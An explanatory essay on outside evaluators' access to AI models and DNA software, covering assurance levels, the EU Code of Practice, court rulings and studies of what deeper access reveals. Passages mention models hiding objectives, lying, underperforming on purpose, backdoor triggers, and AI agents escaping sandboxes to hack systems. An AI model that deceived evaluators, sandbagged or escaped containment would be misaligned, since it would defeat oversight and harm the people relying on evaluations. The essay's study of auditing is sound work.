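In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately developed a theory of why companies might accept checks that nobody can force on them. Suppose four developers each sell a model, and customers who knew how safe each one was would pay \$100 million, \$80 million, \$60 million and \$40 million for them. Customers who know nothing about the models' safety will pay the average, \$70 million, for each.

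The developer of the safest model can earn more by letting an evaluator test it. Customers then know that the safest model is not among the other three and will pay only \$60 million for each of those. The developer of the second-safest model now gains by allowing a test, which lowers the price of the remaining two to \$50 million, and the developer of the third-safest then gains by allowing one too. Only the developer of the least safe model still refuses, and everyone can tell that it refuses because its model is the least safe.

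The theory depends on strong assumptions. If access costs each developer \$15 million in staff time and the risk of leaks, the third developer will refuse, because the test would raise its price by only \$10 million. Customers then can't tell its model from the worst one. Customers also have to know who refused and care about it. A company that buys a model to write software might not pay much extra for proof that the model can't help anyone make a pathogen, since most of the victims would be other people. A defendant facing a DNA statistic isn't a customer, so he can't switch to another vendor.

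### When an auditor can't count the stock

Financial auditors already have a procedure for clients who withhold evidence. Suppose a retailer's accounts include €40 million of stock, and the retailer won't let the auditor into the warehouse to count it, which auditors call a scope limitation. Under the international standard ISA 705, the auditor asks management to lift the restriction. If management won't, the auditor takes the matter to the board and looks for another way to check the figure, such as delivery records.

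If that fails too, the outcome depends on how much damage the gap could do:

- If the possible error is material, meaning big enough to affect readers' decisions, but confined to one part of the accounts, the auditor gives a qualified opinion. It says that the accounts are fair "except for the possible effects" of the uncounted stock.
- If the error could be material and also pervasive, so that it might undermine the accounts as a whole, the auditor resigns or, where that isn't practicable, issues a disclaimer, which declines to give any opinion.

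The US standard, AS 3105, is stricter about restrictions imposed by the client. If they are significant, the auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion. Under another international standard, ISA 210, an auditor should normally decline the job if the client's proposed terms would make a disclaimer inevitable. An AI evaluator could likewise decline a contract that ruled out the only test that mattered.

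The auditor does not claim in any of these cases that the stock is missing. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw "adverse inferences" when a company refuses access without adequate justification. They cite ISA 705 and AS 3105 as precedents, but neither standard goes that far. An auditor gives an adverse opinion only with evidence that the accounts are materially wrong, and being refused entry to a warehouse is not such evidence. The accountants' approach is probably better for AI as well, because the evaluator only has to defend what she knows, and readers can still infer the worst from the refusal.

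Companies worry about scope limitations, which are restrictions on what an auditor can examine, because other people act on them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission generally won't accept an audit report qualified for this reason, so a listed company that keeps its auditor out of a warehouse has a serious problem. An AI developer can release a model without any outside opinion, so it has less to fear from an unfavorable one.

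### The same device in an AI evaluation

An evaluator checking the developer's claim in the release case might report as follows, depending on what the developer allowed.

| What the developer allowed | What the evaluator could write |
|---|---|
| Several weeks with the model, safeguards off, plus the records of the developer's own test | "We found no sign that the model gives a novice serious help in making a pathogen." |
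| The same, without the records | "We found no such sign in our own tests. The developer declined to show us its records, so we could not check its published score." |
| Only the public version, with its filters on | "We give no opinion on what the underlying model can do. The developer declined to let us test it without filters." |
| Nothing | No report, unless the evaluator publishes the refusal itself |

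The missing records justify only a qualification, because the evaluator could still test the model herself. With the filters on, she can't test the claim at all, so she should disclaim. Writing that she "found no sign" of danger and mentioning the filters in a footnote would be misleading, since many readers would skip the footnote.

The last row describes the release case, where the comparison with accounting is less useful. A listed company must have an auditor, so a missing opinion is conspicuous. But nobody expects an evaluator's report on every AI model, so a customer can infer very little when one is missing.

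### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues also propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that would show readers how much they can trust an audit. The costs are loose estimates, and the dates are forecasts from January 2026.

| Level | Usual length | What the audit could still miss | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Abilities that take skill to bring out, and anything the company hides | \$300,000 to \$600,000 | Already |
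| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Problems outside the areas sampled, and sophisticated fraud | \$1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Completely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

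At AAL-1 the auditors mostly take the company's word for what they can't see. At AAL-2 they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, for example by repeating some of the company's tests. AAL-4 is for situations in which the parties don't trust each other, such as an arms-control treaty covering AI. The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

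The AAL scale could make a partial refusal easier to understand. Even AAL-1, the lowest level, normally involves switching off the classifiers that block dangerous questions and answers. A developer that allowed tests of only the public version would therefore fall short of AAL-1, and a customer could see that without knowing anything about classifiers. The customer could also put the level it wants in the purchase contract.

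### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice asks developers to arrange outside evaluations. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta did not.

Under the chapter on safety and security, signatories test their most advanced models themselves and also have qualified independent evaluators test them. A signatory can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a suitable reference model whose risks are already known to be acceptable. It can also go ahead without an outside evaluation if it looked early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, but failed to appoint one. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty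 when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

A developer that uses either exception has to justify it in a report to the EU's AI Office. This resembles a scope limitation, except that the developer writes the explanation and the public may see only a summary of the report, or nothing at all.

Neither exception covers trade secrets, so a signatory can't avoid outside testing altogether by saying its model is confidential. But the Code lets the developer choose the evaluator, so in the release case it could turn our evaluator away, hire a different one and still comply. After release, signatories should also give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access, including to versions with the fewest safeguards, and should not retaliate against those who test responsibly. Models that are similarly safe or safer are again exempt.

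### Britain loses access and gets it back

AISI's exclusion from Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 was the first serious test of the voluntary approach. Anthropic announced that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to widen access, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that nobody outside the US had the model. Other British officials saw signs of a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies, ITPro reported.

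The White House asked for US agencies to test new models first. A senior official told Politico that the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, and that this was the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies". OpenAI and Anthropic did not give their own accounts. The British government played the matter down, but also said that the risks "do not stop at national borders", according to Business Standard.

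The White House's reason is unrelated to the quality of AISI's testing. If US agencies only wanted to test first, AISI could have tested second, and it did test GPT-6 Astra before that model's public release. But no developer had to delay a release until AISI had finished.

The administration had dropped its request by 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher relays a report that this followed private lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Later that month the British government announced another £120 million for AISI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November, and this time AISI, METR and Frontier Design had examined the underlying model beforehand, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with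 stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

Supporters of voluntary access can fairly say that diplomacy restored AISI's access within weeks, much faster than a fine would have. A British law compelling access might not have worked anyway. Earlier in 2026 the US government had stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, and it could have issued a similar order about tests. Still, AISI regained access because a minister persuaded the White House, which could change its mind again and stop a developer from honouring its agreement with AISI.

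Government pressure also makes a published refusal less informative. In the earlier example, a model that had passed its developer's own test still had a 3.2% chance of being dangerous. Suppose developers refuse outside tests for 60% of the dangerous models that pass and only 20% of the safe ones. A refusal then triples the odds of danger, which raises the probability to about 9%. If a government tells every developer to refuse, refusal is equally likely for safe and dangerous models, and the probability stays at 3.2%. Readers therefore need to know why the developer refused.

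### Promises of employee-level access

On 12 September, Anthropic pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company with the same access as its employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Taken literally, these pledges would make most refusals impossible, because an evaluator with an employee's access can open files without asking for each one.

In the more modest White House accord of 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI agreed to internal controls and outside auditors. The accord isn't legally enforceable, so a company that refused its auditor access would break a public promise but not the law.

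In November, OpenAI reached agreements with four outside assessors, which it presented as support for its commitments under the accord. The agreements fell well short of employee-level access, as critics pointed out in MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier pledge, and that none of the four assessments will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He quotes Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher who had recently left OpenAI and had watched outside auditors haggle over small improvements in access. Balesni had asked colleagues why, after Altman's promise, they were negotiating at all.

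In October, METR proposed that outside evaluators should ideally get the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same questions. OpenAI conceded in a footnote to its announcement that METR's assessment would be narrower than that proposal, Mother Jones reported.

The agreements are much better on disclosure. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the nonprofit research lab Transluce, sets out the terms of a six-week study of how OpenAI tests its models for deception and similar behaviour. Transluce can ask for more access during the study, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

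Apollo Research has a similar right to explain the limits of its work, which its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but it can't ask for removal just because a finding is unfavourable.

These terms come close to a scope limitation, and OpenAI accepted them without a court order. The main gap concerns models that OpenAI uses internally but has not released. Transluce will test at least one of these, but it can't publish the results and will give them only to the board's safety committee. If Transluce finds something alarming, the public may have to trust the committee to deal with it.

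### Refusals that nobody hears about

Many refusals probably stay secret, so the threat of publicity can't discourage them. Brundage and colleagues found that developers usually negotiate one-off, confidential contracts with evaluators, and that sometimes even the evaluator's name is not public. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back also has a reason to keep quiet about what she wasn't shown.

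Governments can be just as secretive. The public learned of the White House's September request because someone told Politico. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration has also declined to release key documents about its voluntary testing programme, despite an earlier agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them.

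This is a serious objection to voluntary disclosure, but it isn't a reason to make access compulsory. The law could let developers refuse access but require them to disclose the refusal. American securities law has a similar requirement when a listed company parts with its auditor. The company must announce the change within four business days and disclose any recent disagreement over the scope of the audit. It must also ask the departing auditor for a letter saying whether it agrees with the company's account, and file that letter publicly.

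An AI version could apply whenever a developer publishes a safety claim. The developer would have to list the accredited evaluators who had asked to check the claim, what each had asked for, what the developer had refused, and why. Each evaluator could publish a reply. Limiting the list to accredited evaluators would stop a competitor from inflating the number of refusals by sending hundreds of requests it expected to be refused. The developer wouldn't have to reveal anything about how the model works. If a government had asked the developer to refuse access and had classified that request, the developer might need an exemption, but it could usually still disclose that a government had asked it to refuse.

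The announcement in the release case would then have to include a statement like, "A qualified evaluator asked for several weeks with the model before release, under a confidentiality agreement, to check this result. We declined because we did not want to delay the launch." A customer could wait for a test or buy a different model, and a regulator would know which developer to question first.

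## Can prejudice be shown without seeing the system?

A defendant can't choose the software that analyses the DNA in his case, whereas a customer who learns that a developer turned an evaluator away can buy a different model. If the court requires proof of prejudice, the defendant must show what an inspection he never got would have found. The case for a flat bar on reliance depends heavily on this problem, so it matters how often people can overcome it.

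### The circle

Cen and colleagues trace the problem to two arguments that owners of AI systems use together. The owner first argues that the other side hasn't shown why it needs access. If that fails, the owner argues that the material is a trade secret, private, or too expensive to produce. But the other side usually needs that same material to defeat the first argument. Cen and colleagues call this the "privatization of proof", because a private company ends up controlling what its opponents can prove.

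Opponents also have to rely on the owner's word about what evidence exists. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, authors sued over the use of their books to train Meta's Llama models. Meta's representative testified that the company could find no evidence of what it had downloaded from LibGen, a pirate library, but in April 2025 Meta produced an ex-employee's logs of those downloads. The authors learned of one internal database only because a document Meta had handed over linked to it.

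People can sometimes show that a system is harmful without seeing inside it. From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let software called MiDAS decide, with no human involvement, whether people had claimed benefits fraudulently. The state's auditor general later reviewed more than 22,000 of these fraud findings and concluded that 93% did not involve fraud. A federal appeals court relied on that figure as evidence that the system was very likely to wrongly deprive people of money. Calculating the error rate did not require reading the software's rules, but it did require access to thousands of files, and a single claimant knew only that MiDAS was wrong in her own case.

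An evaluator can check a system's answer against the true answer when one is available, but nobody can look up the correct likelihood ratio for a particular crime-scene DNA mixture.

### Seven kinds of access

Cen and colleagues list seven things that the owner of a system usually has and its opponent lacks. The table applies the list to the DNA case.

| Kind of access | Why it matters | In the DNA case |
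|---|---|---|
| Model | Lets an expert try new inputs | The developer won't let her run the program |
| Data | Shows what the developer built and tested the system on | She has this sample's data, but not the raw data behind the validation studies |
| Documentation | Records design choices that are hard to infer from outputs | She has published papers, but no design documents or bug reports |
| Logs | Show how the system behaves in use | She can't see its results in other cases |
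| Expertise | Helps a party know what to request | She has it, but many defendants can't afford an expert like her |
| Computing power | Limits how many tests a party can run | An ordinary workstation would probably be enough |
| Infrastructure | Makes tests quick to run and analyse | She would have to write her own testing tools |

Arguments about access usually concern the model or its code, but seeing those may not be enough. In the Houston teachers' case, the expert couldn't reproduce the scores even though he had seen part of the source code under a protective order. He also needed data about every other teacher and their pupils.

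A party given access on the owner's computers can also lose its work. *The New York Times* and other newspapers are suing OpenAI over its use of their articles, and OpenAI let them search its training data on machines it controlled. After the newspapers had spent more than 150 hours searching, OpenAI's engineers erased the newspapers' programs and results from one of the machines. OpenAI blamed the way the newspapers had used the machine. The company recovered much of the data but not the file names or folder structure, so the newspapers could no longer use the data to trace their articles.

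Cen and colleagues argue that one kind of access can often make up for the lack of another. An expert who could run the DNA program on 500 of her own mixtures and read the developer's bug reports might not need the code. A judge therefore has options besides ordering the code's release or refusing to order it.

### The three-part test in the DNA case

They also propose a three-part test to help judges decide how much access to order. The judge first compares what each side has. The request fails if the expert could already make her case, or if she couldn't make it even with everything the developer has.

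The expert in the DNA case clearly can't make her argument yet. The second condition is harder to apply, because nobody knows before an inspection whether there is a fault. If a judge required her to show that full access would prove a fault, she would need that access to show that she should get it. It makes more sense to ask whether full access would settle the question either way, and here it probably would.

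In the second step, the judge compares the requested access with the minimum needed to reproduce the basis of the legal claim. The request passes if

$$\frac{B_{\text{requested}}}{R_{\text{requested}}} \geq \frac{B_{\text{minimum}}}{R_{\text{minimum}}},$$

where $B$ is the benefit to the person asking and $R$ is the risk to the owner. A defendant is contesting a claim instead of making one, but the baseline can work for him too. In the DNA case, the minimum is probably letting the expert run the program on mixtures of known composition.

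The benefit of an inspection is what it would cost the evaluator to get equivalent access some other way. This is a crude measure of how much the inspection would help the defence, but the judge doesn't have to guess what the evaluator would find. The risk is the value of the secret, say \$20 million, multiplied by the chance of a leak.

| Request | Benefit | Chance of a leak | Risk | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
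| Run the program (the minimum) | \$200,000 | 0.1% | \$20,000 | 10 |
| Run it and read the code, no protective order | \$600,000 | 1% | \$200,000 | 3 |
| The same, with a protective order | \$600,000 | 0.2% | \$40,000 | 15 |

With these invented figures, the request for the code fails without a protective order and passes with one. The expert should include the protective order in her request, because Cen and colleagues leave most safeguards to the third step, and a request that fails the second step never reaches it. Even if she loses on the code, she can always ask for the minimum, which would require the developer to let her run the program.

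In the third step, the developer can propose an alternative that is equally useful to the expert and has at least as good a ratio. It might offer more test runs and a list of known bugs in place of the code, or accept an adverse inference instead of giving access. An inference suits a company that is being sued, but the developer in the DNA case isn't a party and would readily accept one that hurt only the prosecution. The judge should let only the prosecution choose an inference over access, and only if the inference would help the defendant as much as the test would.

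### Two rulings on TrueAllele

The California Court of Appeal's *The People v. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County* (2015) (*Chubbs*) concerned the murder of a 17-year-old girl in Long Beach in 1977. In 2012 a laboratory matched Martell Chubbs to sperm from her body, with a DNA profile that about one in 10,000 African Americans would share. Prosecutors then sent the evidence to Cybergenetics, whose TrueAllele program calculated that the match was 1.62 quintillion times more probable than a coincidence. The defence wanted the source code so that it could question Mark Perlin, the program's creator, about such a large figure.

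The trial judge ordered disclosure and offered a protective order, but warned that some of the code would come out at trial. Perlin brought an encrypted copy to court. The prosecution then refused to hand it over, and the judge excluded the TrueAllele results.

The appeal court overturned the disclosure order. Chubbs had to make a "particularized showing" that the code was relevant and necessary to his defence. His lawyer said that experts had advised her to ask for it, and his DNA expert, Allan Jamieson, said that examining it was the only satisfactory way to check the analysis. Neither explained how they would use the code or what it might reveal. The court treated the lawyer's good understanding of TrueAllele's method as a sign that she didn't need the code. The court also refused to consider another expert's declaration because the trial judge had never seen it.

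In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the New Jersey Appellate Division reached the opposite result on the same program. In 2017, two police officers in Jersey City saw two men fire into a crowd, killing one person and wounding another. They chased the men and arrested Pickett and another man nearby. TrueAllele linked Pickett to a revolver and a ski mask that police found along his route.

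Pickett's expert, Nathaniel Adams, was a systems engineer who had reviewed the code of two rival DNA programs. His 24-page declaration listed what he needed, including design documents, bug reports, test records and a version of the program he could run. He explained how software engineers use them to check that a program correctly carries out its published method.

The court ordered the state to give him access under a protective order. It told trial judges to consider four things in future cases:

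- whether there is a rational basis for the request, including support from an expert;
- how specific the request is;
- how the court could protect the company's secrets;
- anything else particular to the case.

If these courts had been measuring prejudice, Chubbs should probably have won and Pickett lost. Chubbs's lawyer said that DNA was the only evidence connecting Chubbs to the victim. In Pickett's case, police officers had watched the shooting, and ordinary DNA analysis had already linked him to the mask. Pickett won because his expert explained much better what he would do with the code. Many defendants can't afford that kind of expert.

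It is also hard to tell whether inspecting the code would have helped Chubbs. According to slides by Cybergenetics (2022), a company with an interest in the answer, eight other methods gave likelihood ratios from about 10,000 to more than a quintillion for the same data. All of them supported the match, but a ratio of 10,000 leaves far more room for doubt than TrueAllele's figure, and an inspection might have helped explain the gap. Chubbs pleaded no contest in 2016, so no jury considered the gap.

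California courts continued to refuse access after *Chubbs*. In *California v. Superior Court (Dominguez)* (2018), as summarised by Justia, police had used STRmix to analyse DNA from inside a pair of gloves. A trial judge ordered disclosure of the program, its source code and the developer's internal validation studies, but an appeal court reversed the whole order. Cen and colleagues' argument about substitutes is of little use to a defendant who is denied both the code and the substitutes.

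### What a fault in FST proved

Adams could explain what a code review might find because he had seen what one found in FST, a program that New York City's medical examiner had developed and used in thousands of prosecutions. After a federal judge ordered the office to produce the code in 2016, reviewers found an undocumented step that dropped some locations on the genome when certain frequencies added up to more than 0.97. The validation studies had not revealed this step. The office later stopped using the program.

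This gave Pickett the answer that Chubbs's expert had lacked. A DNA program could pass several validation studies and still contain a serious fault that was discovered only when someone read its code. FST's fault was a good reason to check TrueAllele for one, although it was not evidence that TrueAllele had one.

The court also relied on a weaker example, errors in STRmix. It said the errors had produced false results in 60 cases but accepted that ordinary testing had found them first. According to a news report the court cited, the original and corrected likelihood ratios appeared to be the same. Within two weeks of the ruling, STRmix (2021) published a response saying that some briefs in the case had misdescribed its software.

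When the New Jersey Appellate Division considered the question, eighteen courts had already refused to allow an independent review of TrueAllele's code. The court was not persuaded by those refusals because the first, by a Pennsylvania court in 2012, relied on two studies that Perlin wrote or co-wrote, and later courts, including the one in *Chubbs*, relied on that ruling. Later defendants were therefore denied an independent review partly because earlier courts had ruled without one.

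Cen and colleagues found three TrueAllele disputes in which a court had ordered disclosure. In all three, the defence pointed to errors that outsiders had found in comparable software. The legal standard for scientific evidence made little difference. Evidence from another system is therefore probably the most practical way to show prejudice without seeing the system in dispute.

However, evidence from another system is available only if someone has been able to examine that system. If the federal judge had demanded proof of a fault in FST before ordering disclosure, Pickett would have had a much weaker case. The evaluator in the release case might find such evidence more easily, since anyone can download and test an open-weight model. If outsiders showed that an open-weight model could help make a pathogen even though it had passed its developer's own test, she could cite this as a reason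 to check another developer's claim.

### A lower threshold for access

A court could ease this circularity by requiring less proof before it orders access. A reasonable threshold, close to the one in *Pickett*, would require a qualified expert to name a type of fault, explain how the requested access would reveal it, and show that systems of this kind sometimes have it. The expert would not have to show that this particular system has the fault.

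This threshold would still stop some requests. In *State v. Ghigliotty* (2020), the same New Jersey court overturned an order to disclose the algorithms behind BULLETTRAX, a device that makes three-dimensional images of bullets. Nothing in the record explained why the defence experts needed the algorithms, though the court left open the possibility of a better request.

Developers could fairly object that every defence expert will copy Adams's declaration, so any defendant who can afford an expert will soon meet the threshold. This objection is weaker after the first proper inspection, because the developer can then produce the findings and ask the next expert what the inspection missed. A lower threshold also doesn't help when a developer disobeys an order to give access.

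### A presumption of prejudice

In that situation, a court could presume that the refusal harmed the person who wanted access and require the other side to show that it didn't. The prosecution in the DNA case could show this with independent tests of the same version of the program on similar mixtures. The prosecution may not have the code either, but a police laboratory that pays for the software is in a much better position than the defendant to demand tests. Federal civil courts already do something similar when they expect a party that failed to disclose evidence to prove that the failure was harmless.

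The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which treats software as a product, contains a presumption of this kind. Suppose an AI app tells a diabetic woman to inject far too much insulin, and she ends up in hospital. She sues the developer and produces the app's message and her medical records. Under Article 9, if her facts and evidence make her claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence it has. If the developer doesn't comply, the court must presume under Article 10 that the app was defective, though the developer can try to rebut the presumption.

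A person injured by an app can make a plausible claim without knowing how it works, so she doesn't need to see the system before seeking disclosure. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult after disclosure, Article 10 requires the court to presume a defect once she shows that one is likely. This could be important in cases involving large neural networks.

The presumption of defect depends on a failure to disclose evidence in a lawsuit, so refusing an independent evaluator access before anyone has sued does not trigger it. Courts will also have to decide whether disclosing evidence under the directive includes letting an expert run the model. The directive does not help the defendant in the DNA case, because it covers civil claims for harm such as injury, property damage and lost data, not the admission of evidence in a criminal trial.

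The directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, which has no such presumption. Member states generally can't make the new rules stricter or more lenient. But a directive doesn't by itself impose duties on private companies, so a claimant in a country that misses the deadline may not be able to rely on the presumption.

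### How much a refusal reveals

An adverse inference treats the refusal itself as evidence of a fault. Suppose 10% of systems have a serious fault, and the owners of faulty systems refuse inspections 90% of the time, compared with 50% for other owners. The chance that a system whose owner refuses is faulty is

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.90 \times 0.50} \approx 17\%.$$

The refusal is evidence of a serious fault, but five out of six owners who refuse access have systems without one. How much a court can infer from a refusal depends on how often owners of sound systems also refuse.

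| Owners of faulty systems who refuse | Owners of sound systems who refuse | Chance of a fault after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 10% |
| 90% | 50% | 17% |
| 90% | 10% | 50% |

If developers of faulty and sound systems refuse access equally often, a court can't infer from a refusal that a system is faulty. Disputes over DNA software may be fairly close to this. According to the California Court of Appeal, Perlin told the trial court in a declaration that his company had never shown its code to any outsider, because competitors could copy a product that had cost millions of dollars to develop. He would have had the same commercial reason for secrecy whether or not the program had a fault. Developers have also risked little by refusing, since courts have rarely ordered disclosure.

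A refusal is stronger evidence against the owner after a judge has ordered access on terms that protect the secret, because the owner of a sound system then has little to lose by complying. That makes the last row of the table more realistic. A court should therefore order access first and draw the inference only if the owner disobeys. Even then, the refusal may have an innocent explanation. In *Chubbs*, for example, the judge had warned the prosecution that some of the code would become public.

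The inference may also have little effect on the weight of the evidence. Suppose a faulty DNA program gives an innocent person a likelihood ratio of one million once in every 100 comparisons, and a sound program almost never does. If there is a 10% chance that the program is faulty, the earlier formula reduces that ratio to about 1,000. If the refusal raises the chance to 17%, the ratio falls to about 600. Most of the reduction comes from the lack of good testing, and the refusal adds only a little.

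American judges who give an adverse-inference instruction typically tell jurors that they may, or must, conclude that the missing material would have hurt the party that withheld it. A 17% chance of a fault doesn't support that conclusion. The instruction is easier to defend as a way to pressure parties to disclose, but it may not protect a defendant. Larry Youngblood's jurors were allowed to draw an inference against the state, but they still convicted him of a crime he didn't commit.

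Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) sets a stricter test for electronic records that a party should have kept but lost. A judge can tell jurors to presume that the records were unfavourable to that party, but only if it intended to deprive its opponent of them. A developer that overwrote an old version of its model in a routine update would probably avoid this instruction, however much the evaluator needed that version. The judge could order milder measures to cure prejudice to the evaluator, but would first have to find that the loss had caused it.

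## Can enough access be given without exposing secrets?

Developers who refuse access usually argue that it would expose something valuable or dangerous. This argument is much stronger when the evaluator has asked for more access than the test needs, or when there is no safe way to provide it. If the developer has rejected a workable safeguard, the refusal is harder to defend, and a court has more reason to suspect that the developer is hiding a fault.

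### What more access adds

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that evaluators need more than a system's inputs and outputs. A model's gradients show how a small change to the input would alter the output, so an evaluator who has them can search systematically for prompts that defeat the safeguards. Fine-tuning, or training the model a little further, can bring out dangerous abilities that it doesn't normally display. Casper and colleagues also warned that a developer who knows the questions can game a test that relies only on inputs and outputs.

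*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* cites an exercise in which four teams looked for an objective hidden in a language model. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found it, but the team that could only send queries did not.

In the same paper, researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford tried to measure what each resource contributes. They trained a small neural network, which they call a probe, to do the auditor's job on three tasks. They varied the number of queries the probe could use, its size (as a measure of computing power) and how much of the model it could see. At the lowest level of access, the probe saw only the model's answer. At the next level it saw the scores or probabilities behind the answer, and at the level after that it saw the hidden layers, which are the stages of calculation between input and output.

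| Task | Models | What more access did |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | Reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries often reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 |
| Detect when a developer reports the model's answer to a different question | 1,500 small classifiers | Raised the score from 0.5 to about 0.7 on average |
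| Detect lies | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | The first hidden layer raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each later one by 0.01 or less |

In the second and third tasks, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe with access only to the answers could not detect the switched answers, however many queries it had. A developer can easily report a false answer, but it is much harder to fake all the calculations that would have led to it.

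For lie detection, the developer and the auditor have some room to bargain. A developer that refused to reveal any hidden layers could nearly make up for it by supplying 30 times as much data. The probe scored 0.90 with 3,000 conversations and no hidden layers, compared with 0.92 with 100 conversations and one hidden layer. With 3,000 conversations and one layer, it scored 0.98.

However, this trade worked only for the kind of lie the probe was trained on, and auditors rarely know in advance what kind to look for. With the most data and access, the probe's average score fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on new kinds. For one new kind, access to more of the model made the probe slightly worse, perhaps because it had learned details specific to the lies it was trained on.

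The study has other limits. The classifiers in the first two tasks had only five inputs each, and none of the tasks tested for a dangerous capability. The trade-off charts show the best of 64 runs, chosen by their results on the test data, so they overstate how well the auditor would do in a typical run. But a better method than these probes might achieve more with the same access. The researchers also didn't vary access to weights, training data or documents, so a judge can't use the study to work out how many test runs would make up for not seeing the DNA program's source code.

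Casper and colleagues were therefore right about deliberate deception, but access to internals matters less when the auditor is measuring an average that the outputs already reveal. While lobbying on the AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated, but the fairness result gives it some support.

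### Three levels of access

In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels for tests of dangerous capabilities. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| Level | What the evaluator can do | What the developer discloses | What the evaluator can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query the model, including versions without safety training, read its reasoning and switch off its filters | Risky topics in the training data, a description of the safeguards, and statements about its own tests | Mostly obvious weaknesses |
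| AL2 | Fine-tune the model and see the probability of each output word | How it ran its own tests | A better estimate of the most the model can do, and subtler weaknesses in its safeguards |
| AL3 | Read and change the model's internal calculations, and test its filters separately | Full reports of its own tests and a detailed breakdown of the training data | Hidden abilities, and signs that the model is underperforming on purpose |

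AL1 and AL2 allow at least 20 business days, and AL3 allows more. Some evaluators have had less time than even AL1 allows, including some who had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues think developers could already offer AL2 without much risk. They knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model, so the benefits of AL3 are mostly extrapolated from models that anyone can download.

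The probabilities available at AL2 can save an evaluator a great deal of time. In the earlier example, a dangerous answer appeared once in every 1,000 attempts, and an evaluator who saw only answers needed about 3,000 queries. If that answer is an option in a multiple-choice question, an evaluator with AL2 access can read its probability, 0.1%, after one query. Probabilities help less with long answers, where the danger may lie in the combination of many steps.

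Charnock and colleagues doubt that one kind of access can replace another, which seems to conflict with the November study. They can both be right, because whether a substitute works depends on the fault being looked for. Extra queries can make a measurement more precise, but they are almost useless for finding a single rare trigger. Suppose only one four-word phrase triggers a model's backdoor. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are $10^{16}$ such phrases, so a million random queries would cover one in ten billion of them.

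Some evidence suggests that deeper access helps in practice. OpenAI and Anthropic gave British and American government researchers access to their models and, in some cases, details of how their safeguards worked. The researchers found previously unknown vulnerabilities and ways of attacking the models, according to CyberScoop. It isn't clear how many of these they would have found with black-box access alone.

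### Trade secrets

Courts usually protect trade secrets with a protective order, like the one that let Corey Pickett's expert examine TrueAllele. Such an order can limit who sees the code, where they read it and which software they use. These limits slow the review, and the limits on software are becoming a serious cause of delay.

In March 2026 the Swedish company Sectra Communications sued Cisco and Fortinet in Texas for allegedly infringing a patent on switching phones between Wi-Fi and mobile networks. Sectra's lawyers wanted to analyse the defendants' source code with AI tools, including Cline, Ollama and Qwen. The protective order allowed "licensed software", but the company handing over the code could approve or reject any software used to review it. Cisco and Fortinet rejected the AI tools, and Sectra asked the judge to overrule them.

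Judge Robert Schroeder refused Sectra's request on 4 December (Law360, 2026). He accepted that the tools might break out of the "sandbox", the closed environment where they would run. The defendants had pointed to recent cases of AI agents going online without permission and hacking other systems. The judge found their objections "not unreasonable" and thought Sectra mainly wanted convenience and lower costs.

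Sectra had replied that an escape was impossible because the review computers would not be connected to the internet. That seems a strong answer, since the agents in the recent incidents had got onto the internet. But under this order Sectra had to show that the defendants' objection was unreasonable, which is harder than showing that the risk was small.

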